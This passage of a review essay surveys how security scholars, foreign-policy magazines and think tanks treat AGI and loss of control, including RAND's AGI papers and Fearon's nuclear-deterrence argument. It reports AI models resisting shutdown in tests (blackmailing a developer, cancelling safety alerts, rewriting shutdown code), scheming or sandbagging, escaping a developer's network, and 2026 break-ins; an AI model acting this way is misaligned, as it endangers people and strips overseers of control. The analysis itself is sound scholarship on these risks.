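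In earlier work Payne had concluded that machines would be good at tactics, such as manoeuvre and resupply, and poor at strategy. The essay instead distinguishes decisions, whether tactical or strategic, by how much they depend on social meaning. Some tactical decisions also depend on another person's intentions, as when a child soldier reaches for a gun and may want either to surrender it or to fire.

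Payne remarks that the paper would have ended there a year earlier, but that language models had since made it seem possible that machines would acquire some kind of theory of mind. The evidence was modest. When Payne asked GPT-3 about the future of naval warfare, its first answer favoured submarines and its second described advantages of both submarines and surface ships. Payne thought that even such inconsistent advice could help strategists by suggesting options they had overlooked, and that language models might link several specialised AI systems into something more general.

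Two of these observations bear on misalignment. If developers cannot express what people value as a score, a system that pursues the score may act against those values. Payne also warns that a model's explanation of a weapon design may be plausible without being faithful to how the weapon works, which would be a serious problem for anyone overseeing the model. But Payne draws conclusions about how good an adviser the machine would be, and never asks whether it might resist its users. The essay is about what AI can do and how it reasons, so it does not pass the test for an argument about misalignment.

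Payne had come closer in a 2018 book. According to a review from Air University Press, Payne predicted that AGI would lack the human survival instinct, would not need to behave socially, and would seek perfect solutions where people settle for satisfactory ones. AGI might therefore surprise and disappoint its human masters. In the 2024 essay, Payne again says that today's AI has no innate drive to survive. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, published a decade earlier, does not require such a drive, but Payne does not discuss it in the essay.

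### The Brands volume

Books have given AGI more space. *Geopolitics of AI* (Brands 2026) has eighteen chapters on how the technology will affect great-power rivalry. Alnajar, reviewing it for the *Journal of Peace Research*, calls it the most serious single-volume treatment of AI's strategic stakes so far. Brands, a historian of American strategy who edited the book and wrote its first and last chapters, argues that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Jacquelyn Schneider draws on experiments and wargames to argue that anger or overconfidence is much more likely than fear to make leaders strike first.

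Not all the contributors accept the editor's thesis. Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity that everyone can buy, which would erase the advantage of developing it first. Alnajar adds that Brands himself concludes that rivals eventually overtake first movers, and complains that the book has no Chinese, Indian or Global South contributor. This dispute about AGI concerns whether the United States can stay ahead. Brands's thesis also depends on the leader being able to direct what it has built, because an American lead would not stabilise anything if American developers lost control of their most capable system.

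Two chapters, Paul Scharre's "The AGI moment" and Jim Baker's "Machines and order", deal directly with a world that has AGI or is close to it. Rendall and colleagues cite Scharre for the point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would slow the effects of AGI. They cite Baker for the possibility that AGI could let countries make binding commitments to one another. Neither point concerns a system that its makers cannot correct. But each citation covers only two pages, so they are weak evidence about the rest of each chapter.

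On this evidence, the volume takes AGI as a premise, as did many of the security scholars, including James Fearon and Sarah Kreps, who wrote for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Other authors write about AI and state power without assuming AGI. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)*, a book chapter released in May 2026, presents AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many sectors as electricity did. In its abstract, "control" means control over chips, data centres and industrial capacity.

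### Explanations for the gap

Academic publishing is slow. By the time the *International Studies Review* forum came out in June 2024, GPT-3 was four years old and OpenAI had replaced it with much stronger models. A scholar who began work on misalignment after the warnings of 2023 might well not have had an article in print when Bode reviewed the field. But other subjects faced the same delay, and work on some of them still appeared quickly. Bode cites an article by Steven Feldstein on generative AI, democracy and war, which *Survival* published in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Scholars interested in misalignment had also been able to draw on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* since 2014. Slow publishing can account for part of the shortage before 2025, but much less of what Gunitsky observed in late 2026.

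A lack of cases may have mattered more. Political scientists usually test claims against historical episodes or data, and no AI system has yet caused a severe loss of control. In the forum that Baele and Bukhari introduce, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen criticise work on AI and war for reasoning from the technology's characteristics without empirical evidence. They say that early research on cyber conflict made the same mistake and encouraged talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Scholars who remember that episode have good reason to be wary of writing about superintelligence. Gunitsky similarly points out that the probabilities AI researchers attach to extinction are degrees of confidence, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

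International relations has never required actual cases to study a subject. One of its largest literatures is about nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, which has not happened. Scholars studied it through deductive theory, simulations and the history of near misses, and they could study misalignment in the same way. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 now give them some minor cases to start from.

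Some scholars probably doubt the people who issue the warnings. Gunitsky suspects that many colleagues are sceptical of what AI executives say, and thinks they are right to be. An executive who describes a product as powerful enough to end civilisation is also advertising it. Bode worries about hype too, and objects that governments treat company representatives as the natural experts on AI, at the expense of other kinds of knowledge. Distrust of executives is a poor reason to dismiss the risk, however, because some of the 2023 signatories who shared the concern were academic researchers with no product to sell. It also doesn't explain the silence, since a scholar who thought the warnings were marketing could write an article to show it, and that article would count as an argument about the risk.

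The explanation that best fits the record is that scholars habitually treat AI as a tool. Bode found two views of technology in strategic studies. In the first, technologies are neutral instruments that states use for their own ends, so they are of little theoretical interest in themselves. In the second, technology develops by its own logic and states can only adapt. Neither view allows for a particular system that pursues a goal and works around the people who try to stop it. Even scholars who want the field to consider more actors would add companies and poorer countries, not AI systems. Most of the literature on the balance of power is still about what AI does for the side that has it.

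Calling this a habit may be unfair. Perhaps these scholars considered whether AI could become more than a tool and decided that it could not. If so, few have published their reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they reached this view themselves or inherited it. Articles written after the incidents of 2026 should help show which explanation is stronger. If scholars were mainly waiting for cases, some will now use the incidents to argue about misalignment. If the idea of AI as a tool is the main obstacle, they will more often ask what the incidents mean for the balance between the United States and China.

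## Foreign-policy magazines, think tanks and university programmes

Scholars could publish on uncontrolled AI sooner outside the journals, because a foreign-policy magazine can publish an essay within weeks and a think tank can finish a report within months. Magazines and think tanks began writing about AGI early, but most of their writers took the idea of losing control from AI researchers and went straight on to recommend what Washington and Beijing should do.

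### *Foreign Affairs* in 2023

*Foreign Affairs* is the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, it published *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). *The AI Power Paradox* argued that AI was moving power from governments to the companies that build it. Ian Bremmer heads a political-risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman was then chief executive of one of those companies, Inflection AI. They sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive, with misinformation first, then autonomous warfare, and last an AGI that became "self-directed, self-replicating, and self-improving beyond human control". They called this last danger "admittedly speculative".

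Bremmer and Suleyman returned to this risk in two of their recommendations. They wanted rules that covered every country and company, because a single "breakout" model could do untold damage. One country's failure to cut carbon emissions does limited harm, but AI safety depends on the weakest participant. If each of 50 developers independently had a 1% chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. Bremmer and Suleyman also thought that uncontrolled, self-replicating AGIs, if invented, would give the United States and China strong reasons to cooperate. They did not explain how a model would break out or why it would copy itself against its makers' wishes. Their main proposals did not depend on the AGI scenario, since the risks from leaked models and criminals would have justified much the same rules.

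In October, Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, asked whether machines with superhuman capabilities would threaten humanity's position, and answered that nobody could say with confidence. Henry Kissinger was a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist known for a study of the Cuban missile crisis. They still said that countries had to agree on limits "before machines begin to set their own objectives", which some experts thought likely within five years. Kissinger and Allison did not name the experts or explain what setting an objective would involve, though they mentioned two years of discussions with technology leaders. Their case for urgency depended on the experts' forecast, because American and Soviet negotiators had taken decades to agree on nuclear limits and the forecast suggested that there would be less time for AI.

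Kissinger and Allison took as their model the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow found shared interests while remaining enemies and competitors. The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kissinger and Allison wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to begin with a private conversation about AI. They dismissed the pause that Elon Musk had demanded and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, comparing both to failed plans of the 1940s that would have required great powers to give up sovereignty.

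The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply from an Australian security institute, objected that Beijing was unlikely to help build a system for controlling AI while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips. This was a good practical objection to the diplomacy, but it left open whether machines would ever set their own objectives.

### Commissions and forums in 2025

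RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gave academics a reason to write about AGI by jointly commissioning a collection of papers, which RAND published in September 2025. Michael Horowitz, one of the collection's editors, had considered only narrow AI in his 2018 article on the balance of power.

According to the editors' summary, the authors discussed whether the uncertain period before AGI was more dangerous than the race itself, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. Some thought traditional arms control unsuitable and proposed alternatives such as an "AI cartel". The summary presents these issues as choices for governments, such as between speed and caution, but does not cover whether a government that won the race could control its AGI.

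A commissioned paper is weaker evidence of a scholar's concern than an article the scholar chose to write, because someone else picked the question, even if the scholar agreed that it deserved an answer. The commissions did lead prominent theorists such as James Fearon to write about AGI, which the journals had not done. RAND researchers have also built a mathematical model of the debate over the AGI race, so that policymakers can compare strategies without first taking a side.

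The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which works mainly on nuclear and other weapons, took up loss of control at a forum in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, co-hosted the forum and so helped bring the subject to arms-control specialists. According to FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), policymakers and experts discussed misuse, proliferation and possible loss of control, and looked for "no-regrets" actions that would make sense however the technology developed. FAS later published a broader report, *Converging Risks* (2026), on AI and the future of global security.

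Other authors included the risk without having to decide how likely it was. A CNAS report by Bill Drexel, released in April 2025, treated catastrophic risks as one of four areas in which competition between the United States and China could change the world. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of a strategy paper published in Time, imagined China coming close to superintelligence first. It argued that this would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing could control the system, and that in either case Washington might threaten to sabotage Chinese data centres.

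In December The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary that CNAS reposted, argued that because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it, policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcome. This is sensible if the precautions do little harm. But a ban on the most advanced AI might delay new medicines or leave a rival ahead, and to judge whether a ban is worth these risks, a government needs some idea of how likely the worst outcome is.

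### Strategies for superintelligence in 2026

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) gave loss of control a larger role than the 2023 *Foreign Affairs* articles had. Jake Sullivan had been Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student, had built AI systems in the US government. They asked whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will be able to copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman advised officials to choose the world they thought most likely, then check how each policy would perform in the others.

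Sullivan and Feldman discussed loss of control mainly in the worlds with superintelligence. If China is racing and copying is hard, avoiding loss of control becomes a central subject for American and Chinese diplomats, who might agree to limit development until safety work catches up. Sullivan and Feldman expected such a deal to be fragile, because each side could gain by cheating and would struggle to verify what the other was doing. If copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States could slow down on its own. In a world without superintelligence where China is racing, they advised officials to worry less about loss of control and more about misuse.

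That last piece of advice looks worse now than when it was given, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not superintelligent. Sullivan and Feldman also defined loss of control as the result of deploying systems whose behaviour humans can no longer reliably control, and a system could fit that description without being more intelligent than people.

A second difficulty is that none of their three questions is about whether a superintelligence would do what its owner wanted. They suggested that a later version of the framework might distinguish "beneficial" from "dangerous" superintelligence, once superintelligence was clearly within reach. But some of their present advice depends on the answer. In the scenario where only the United States achieves superintelligence, they say the main problem is how to use and manage its lead. The United States would have no lead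 if the system ignored its instructions.

Jacob Stokes discussed the possibility more directly in August in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which lists loss of control among the ways AGI could affect geopolitics. Few of its nine recommendations would address that danger. Talks with China about AGI and a system for tracking what the most advanced models can do might help. But Stokes also recommended that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China built it first. If the Chinese system were misaligned, a faithful copy would be too, and American engineers would probably know less about its training than its developers did.

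Sebastian Mallaby, a CFR fellow who has written a book about the AI laboratory DeepMind, is more doubtful about superintelligence. In *Foreign Affairs*, Mallaby described an "AI trilemma" facing American policymakers, who want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, though steps towards one goal can set back another. Mallaby has also attacked the belief that whoever first builds a self-improving AI has won, which he calls the "singularity delusion". One reason he gives is that organisations take time to adopt new technology.

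In an interview recorded in June 2026 and reissued as CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby named two big risks from AI, a war between superpowers and the spread of powerful models to criminals, terrorists and rogue states. He wanted a federal agency to test every advanced model before release, as regulators test drugs. His examples of a failed test were help with a bioweapon, a cyberattack or flooding a city, and did not include misalignment. Dan Kurtz-Phelan, the magazine's editor, who conducted the interview, called some of the safety risks "outlandish". Mallaby did say that competition had trapped the laboratories and that only the American and Chinese governments could impose a slowdown.

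Specialists in arms control disagreed over the summer about whether treaties could help. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) conceded, unusually for security scholars, that the design of AI tools may be starting to shape world order as much as their users' choices do. They were still mainly concerned with weapons of mass destruction, and the new actors they wanted colleagues to notice were the laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) started from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power. This assumes that the state controls the AI system, and misalignment would remove that control.

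Attitudes to warnings about AGI had changed, sometimes without any change in the analysis. Zweibelson recalls in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that until recently, strategists and foreign-policy experts could laugh at the futurists who gave such warnings. Marine Corps University Press published the article, so at least one military publisher had come to take the subject seriously. However, Zweibelson uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, which obscures a dispute over whether one would lead to the other. A machine that matched skilled people might take decades to surpass them all, or might never do so.

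### Where the think tanks got their evidence

CFR's most direct treatment of misalignment was *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, a 2026 essay by Gordon Goldstein, a fellow who had written a history of the decisions that led to the Vietnam War. He described a crisis in which people could use AI to make weapons and the models themselves could deceive their makers and go rogue.

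Goldstein's evidence for the second danger came from tests by AI companies and safety researchers. In one from 2025, an Anthropic model tried to blackmail its creator over an affair after receiving information that it was about to be shut down. In another, researchers gave sixteen models a scenario in which an executive who planned to terminate them was trapped in a room running out of oxygen. Many of the models cancelled the safety alerts. An OpenAI model rewrote code to block its shutdown. Goldstein also cited warnings from Bengio, Hinton and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

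The tests deserve attention because they concern resistance to shutdown, the step in the argument that most distinguishes misalignment from ordinary malfunction. But Goldstein gives no rates and says little about how the researchers set up the scenarios. Blackmail in most trials raises different questions from blackmail in one trial in a thousand, and we learn less from it if the prompt left the model few other ways to avoid shutdown.

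Surprisingly for a foreign-policy writer, Goldstein looks to companies rather than governments for a remedy. Goldstein argues that governments are years from agreement, so the companies must form a coalition, adopt common tests and pay for an independent research centre. Goldstein also wants international security specialists to join the work, but for their experience with chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, which would help mostly with misuse. Goldstein leaves AI researchers to work out why models go rogue and how to prevent it. In a later CFR essay, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein supported Anthropic's call for AI arms control but warned that it would be difficult to achieve.

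In Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, another CFR essay, the estimate that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years depends on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. Segal attributes to laboratory leaders the belief that these laws will continue to hold.

### The alarm of September 2026

By late summer, the evidence came from actual events as well as staged tests. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, after an incident affecting users of the code-storage site GitHub, the UK AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

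In the second week of September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". UnHerd (2026) reported that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced a bill in the British parliament the day before to prohibit superintelligence. Sobel said the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10 to 25%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade but judged current models low-risk.

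Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for the industry to slow down. He warned on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

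In March, the London policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which examined how a crisis could push governments to coordinate. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) later took Anthropic's warning seriously, "but not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing". The institute's director, Bronwen Maddox, also devoted a podcast episode to whether AI development should slow down.

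Krasodomski had reason to worry about how people would use the warning. Safety rules can cost a new company more than an established one, and a general slowdown tends to keep the leaders ahead. A government told that superintelligence is close may also decide to build it before China does. Political scientists can assess these effects better than they can judge how a model will behave, but doing so doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

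Some commentators were less willing to accept it. Niall Ferguson, a historian who often writes on foreign policy, argued that rational decisions are least likely just when everyone starts talking about an issue. In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), he expected AI to bring the next attack on the scale of 9/11, the next financial crisis, the next pandemic and perhaps the next world war. All four have happened before without AI, and none requires an AI with goals of its own. UnHerd's commentator pointed out that humanity had already survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. That record is somewhat reassuring, but an AI might be able to plan around human responses, which none of those threats could do.

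### A Chinese party journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" reported that month that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

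*Qiushi* exists to explain the party's thinking, so its editors' choices carry political weight that an independent magazine's do not. The essay is good evidence that people near the centre of the party consider the danger fit to discuss, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own laboratories, since publishing a warning does not commit the government to anything. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that Washington and Beijing both feared a rival's lead more than any theoretical risk from the technology. Mallaby, who visited four Chinese cities in March 2026, found that people there talked about AI safety more than Washington sometimes assumes. Both observations could be right, because a government can take the risk seriously and still fear falling behind more.

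### What editors and referees ask for

Magazine editors want an essay to be clear, timely and useful to policymakers. Kissinger and Allison's remark about machines setting their own objectives met all three demands, even though readers could not find out which experts had made the forecast. The anonymous specialists who referee articles for journals would probably have begun by asking what the remark meant, since the boat-racing agent was already pursuing something its developers did not intend, but nobody had trouble switching it off. They could then have asked who the experts were, why such a machine would resist correction and how Kissinger and Allison answered known objections. They would have wanted Goldstein to give the rates and conditions of the tests.

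Peer review has limits when the subject is misalignment. A referee chosen for knowledge of deterrence can catch mistakes about deterrence but may have to trust claims about machine learning. An author can then satisfy the referee with a citation, which may be to a magazine, as some of Rendall and colleagues' were. A claim can therefore reach a journal without anyone in international relations having tested it.

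Referees also ask for cases, but an editor of opinion pieces can accept an author's authority instead. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute, has published both refereed work and opinion. Its journal published Bode's 2024 survey of the literature, and its website later carried *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, in which a former British defence secretary says that AI has displaced nuclear war as the gravest threat to humanity. The author recalls secret briefings on the effects of nuclear war. Those briefings are a good reason to trust a former minister on that subject, but they don't help predict whether an AI system will resist its makers.

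## AGI and the nuclear revolution

Security scholars who write about AGI mostly ask what it would do for the country that owned it, and they often compare it with nuclear weapons. RAND researchers Mitre and Joel Predd began with a broader list of dangers, which Mitre (2025) presented to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

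1. *Wonder weapons.* AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind.
2. *Systemic shifts.* AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, in favour of the countries that adopt it best.
3. *Empowered nonexperts.* AGI might coach people with little training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. *Artificial entities.* AGI might become an independent actor that its makers do not control.
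5. *Instability.* The race to build AGI might lead to war, even if its supposed advantages turned out to be imaginary.

The fourth problem includes loss of control over misaligned AI. Mitre told the senators that an AGI with advanced programming skills might break out of its confines, act against its designers' intentions and resist being turned off. Mitre cited only Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony for this, so a security institute was passing on an AI researcher's warning. The problems also depend on one another, since treating a wonder weapon as an advantage assumes that the AGI obeys.

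James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for explaining why rational governments fight costly wars, used the list in his paper for RAND's collection on the AGI race. He concluded that the first two problems were too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He was more worried about the third and, to some extent, the fifth. He wrote that he did "not have considered views" on the fourth.

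### Why nuclear weapons protect weak states

The nuclear revolution is the thesis that secure nuclear retaliation makes it nearly impossible to conquer a nuclear-armed state. Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that the size of the explosion matters less than people think.

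North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. With nuclear weapons, it can now deter an invasion by itself, although the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon argues that invading North Korea would be no safer even if AGI made the American economy many times larger.

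He compares conflict between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

This protection does not cover everything a state wants, which gives rise to the stability–instability paradox that Johnson revisited. Fearon expects that AGI could help a country seize marginal territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

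### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

AGI could undo the nuclear revolution only if it let its owner destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop almost every bomb from reaching its target. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. If an opponent has 100 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 37% (0.99^100). If the chance per target rises to 99.9%, the attacker succeeds about 90% of the time, leaving roughly one chance in ten of losing a city. This calculation treats the targets as independent, though a single software fault could spoil the whole attack. Fearon adds that the attacker could not know the true odds, because nobody can rehearse the strike against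 the real forces. AGI could run simulations, but their assumptions would also be untested.

The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that decoys could prevent any computer from successfully combining the sensor data. If AGI made the oceans transparent, the United States could move missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move its submarines to Lake Baikal, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not follow. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026) also recommended that American forces look for ways to use AI in deception.

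A cyberattack might disable the opponent's communications instead of its missiles. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Governments can also disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and protect their orders with printed tables of random codes.

Perfect defence is harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that feared a perfect missile defence could deliver its bombs by other means. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a government might smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

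Fearon accepts that AGI could affect the nuclear balance. Better targeting could lead governments to build more weapons, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. He thinks a threatened state would have effective ways to restore its ability to retaliate, though he grants that politics and bureaucracy would affect how quickly it did so. Speed could be a serious problem, because submarines take years to build and a system that improved within months could open a gap long before the opponent could close it. A state that already hides its forces well would have less to fear from this.

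### Calvinball and the limits of AGI

Fearon thinks discussions of AGI can turn into Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone supposes that AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system, he replies that the country can disconnect it. But then AGI might brainwash or blackmail the officers who run the system, and Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that. Similarly, if AGI provides a perfect missile shield, the opponent can smuggle in bombs, but someone can then suppose that AGI could catch every smuggler.

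Fearon objects that assuming unlimited powers leaves nothing useful to discuss. If AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational course would be to destroy all research on it, everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would not make sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with them. Fearon expects readers to reject this conclusion, but supporters of the British bill to prohibit superintelligence already accept a milder version of it.

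Fearon then proposes some limits that hold for any intelligence. If a general chooses a route of attack by privately tossing a coin, AGI cannot know the route before the order goes out. It also cannot foresee whether a particular war will break out several years from now, because too many small, unobserved events affect the outcome. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a similar case from physics. In chaotic systems, even atomic-scale uncertainty can grow until nobody can predict the motion.

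Another limit on AGI comes from the theory of collective choice. A brilliant design for a drone swarm becomes a weapon only after factory managers, suppliers and officers have made thousands of decisions. These people want different things and withhold some of what they know. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so AGI could not find such a rule either.

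These limits rule out an all-knowing AGI, but a system could fall far short of that and still easily outperform people. One reader made this point on the forum LessWrong in reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, imagining an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each working at 100 times human speed. Such an AI could not predict the general's coin toss, but it would be a formidable opponent in most other ways.

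### The other authors

Of the four papers besides Fearon's, only one gave misalignment much attention. An author who did not mention it had not necessarily dismissed it, because the collection's editors had asked for papers on competition for AGI and let the authors define the term.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argued that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it. Fast, visible progress might then be safer than slow, secret progress. Kreps saw AGI as a forecasting tool that could show leaders how a rival was likely to interpret sanctions or a blockade. She considered the risks that the tool would make mistakes and that governments would trust it too much, but not the risk that it might have aims of its own. A misaligned forecaster could mislead both sides if they relied on it.

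Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stressed that war depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack a rival's data centres because it expected to lose the race, even if AGI would never have given the rival the power it feared. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), so Beijing may not have the fears that Washington expects.

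Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These approaches can conflict, because a country cannot both make its data centres invulnerable and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. He mentions misalignment only in a footnote, where he sets aside the possibility of AI taking control of weapons and starting wars by itself. He calls this unlikely and avoidable in the near term but gives no reasons.

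Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, argued that governments could not verify a treaty on AI. Civilian and military systems look alike, and inspectors who examined them closely enough to tell the difference would learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe proposed instead that the leading countries and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for instance by marking it with digital watermarks. They based the idea partly on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of nuclear technology. They worried about governments deceiving one another, not about misaligned AI, but one rule they suggested, that people should be able to follow a military system's reasoning, might help overseers notice misalignment.

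Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, was the exception. He listed loss of control among the crises that competition could cause, along with a flash war, a pre-emptive war and a terrorist attack using AI. He argued that companies were already cutting corners. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The three leading laboratories said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

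Brundage also gave reasons to expect misalignment. He argued that developers are getting better at building systems that know what people want, but that it is harder to build systems that care. His example of instrumental convergence was a system that hacks its way out of its developer's network to advance mathematics undisturbed. Brundage is an AI policy researcher, so the volume's fullest account of misalignment came from outside international relations.

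Two essays that Perry World House published in November 2025 were closer to Fearon's view. Weisiger argued that predictability is dangerous in war, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. When Germany conquered France in 1940, its army could have been cut off if the French and British had understood the plan sooner. AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger also expected a military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could exploit. Such blind spots are failures of reasoning, and Weisiger did not discuss a system with goals that its makers did not intend.

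Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, classes AGI with radio and the internet as an information technology, which has military effects only when people connect it to other equipment. Governments have signed treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, but have agreed on little more than standards and voluntary norms for cyberattacks. Dumbacher cites Fearon for the claim that AGI cannot supplant the nuclear revolution, and mentions misalignment only in a single clause, about models that might scheme or deliberately underperform in military tests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly emphasizes operational dangers such as accidents, miscalculation by machines and the speed of war.

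### Preventive attack and the Rideout strategy

A government may start a war now because it expects to be weaker later. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a race for AGI would create this motive. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

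They started from the claim that AGI would transform the balance of power and examined the political consequences. Both motives they compared concern the advantages of owning AGI. Misalignment could provide another motive, because a government that expected a rival to lose control of its AGI would have a reason to attack even if it did not fear the rival itself.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hoped the threat of attack would create stability, an idea they called "mutually assured AI malfunction". Any country that wanted to dominate the others through AI would hold back because it would expect them to sabotage the project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal for RAND.

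In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argued that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to assess the other's progress, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposed that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it took. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

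In setting out the strategy, Frelinger and Mueller name aggression and escalation between states as the dangers and do not mention misalignment. Resilience could even make misalignment harder to deal with, because an AI system spread over many sites so that no enemy could disable it might also be harder for its own operators to switch off.

### Does it follow that the dangers are overstated?

RAND's editors wrote in their introduction to the volume that, on Fearon's account, the worst-case impacts of AGI are "potentially overstated". Fearon concluded only that governments have less reason to take costly or extreme measures for fear that a rival will get AGI first. The editors' claim follows from his only if the worst thing AGI could do is let one state dominate another.

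Fearon himself would probably reject that assumption. He writes that if AGI let people everywhere make a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against such a person, who may have no country to lose. Because he leaves the fourth problem open, he also cannot show that the danger from misaligned AI is small.

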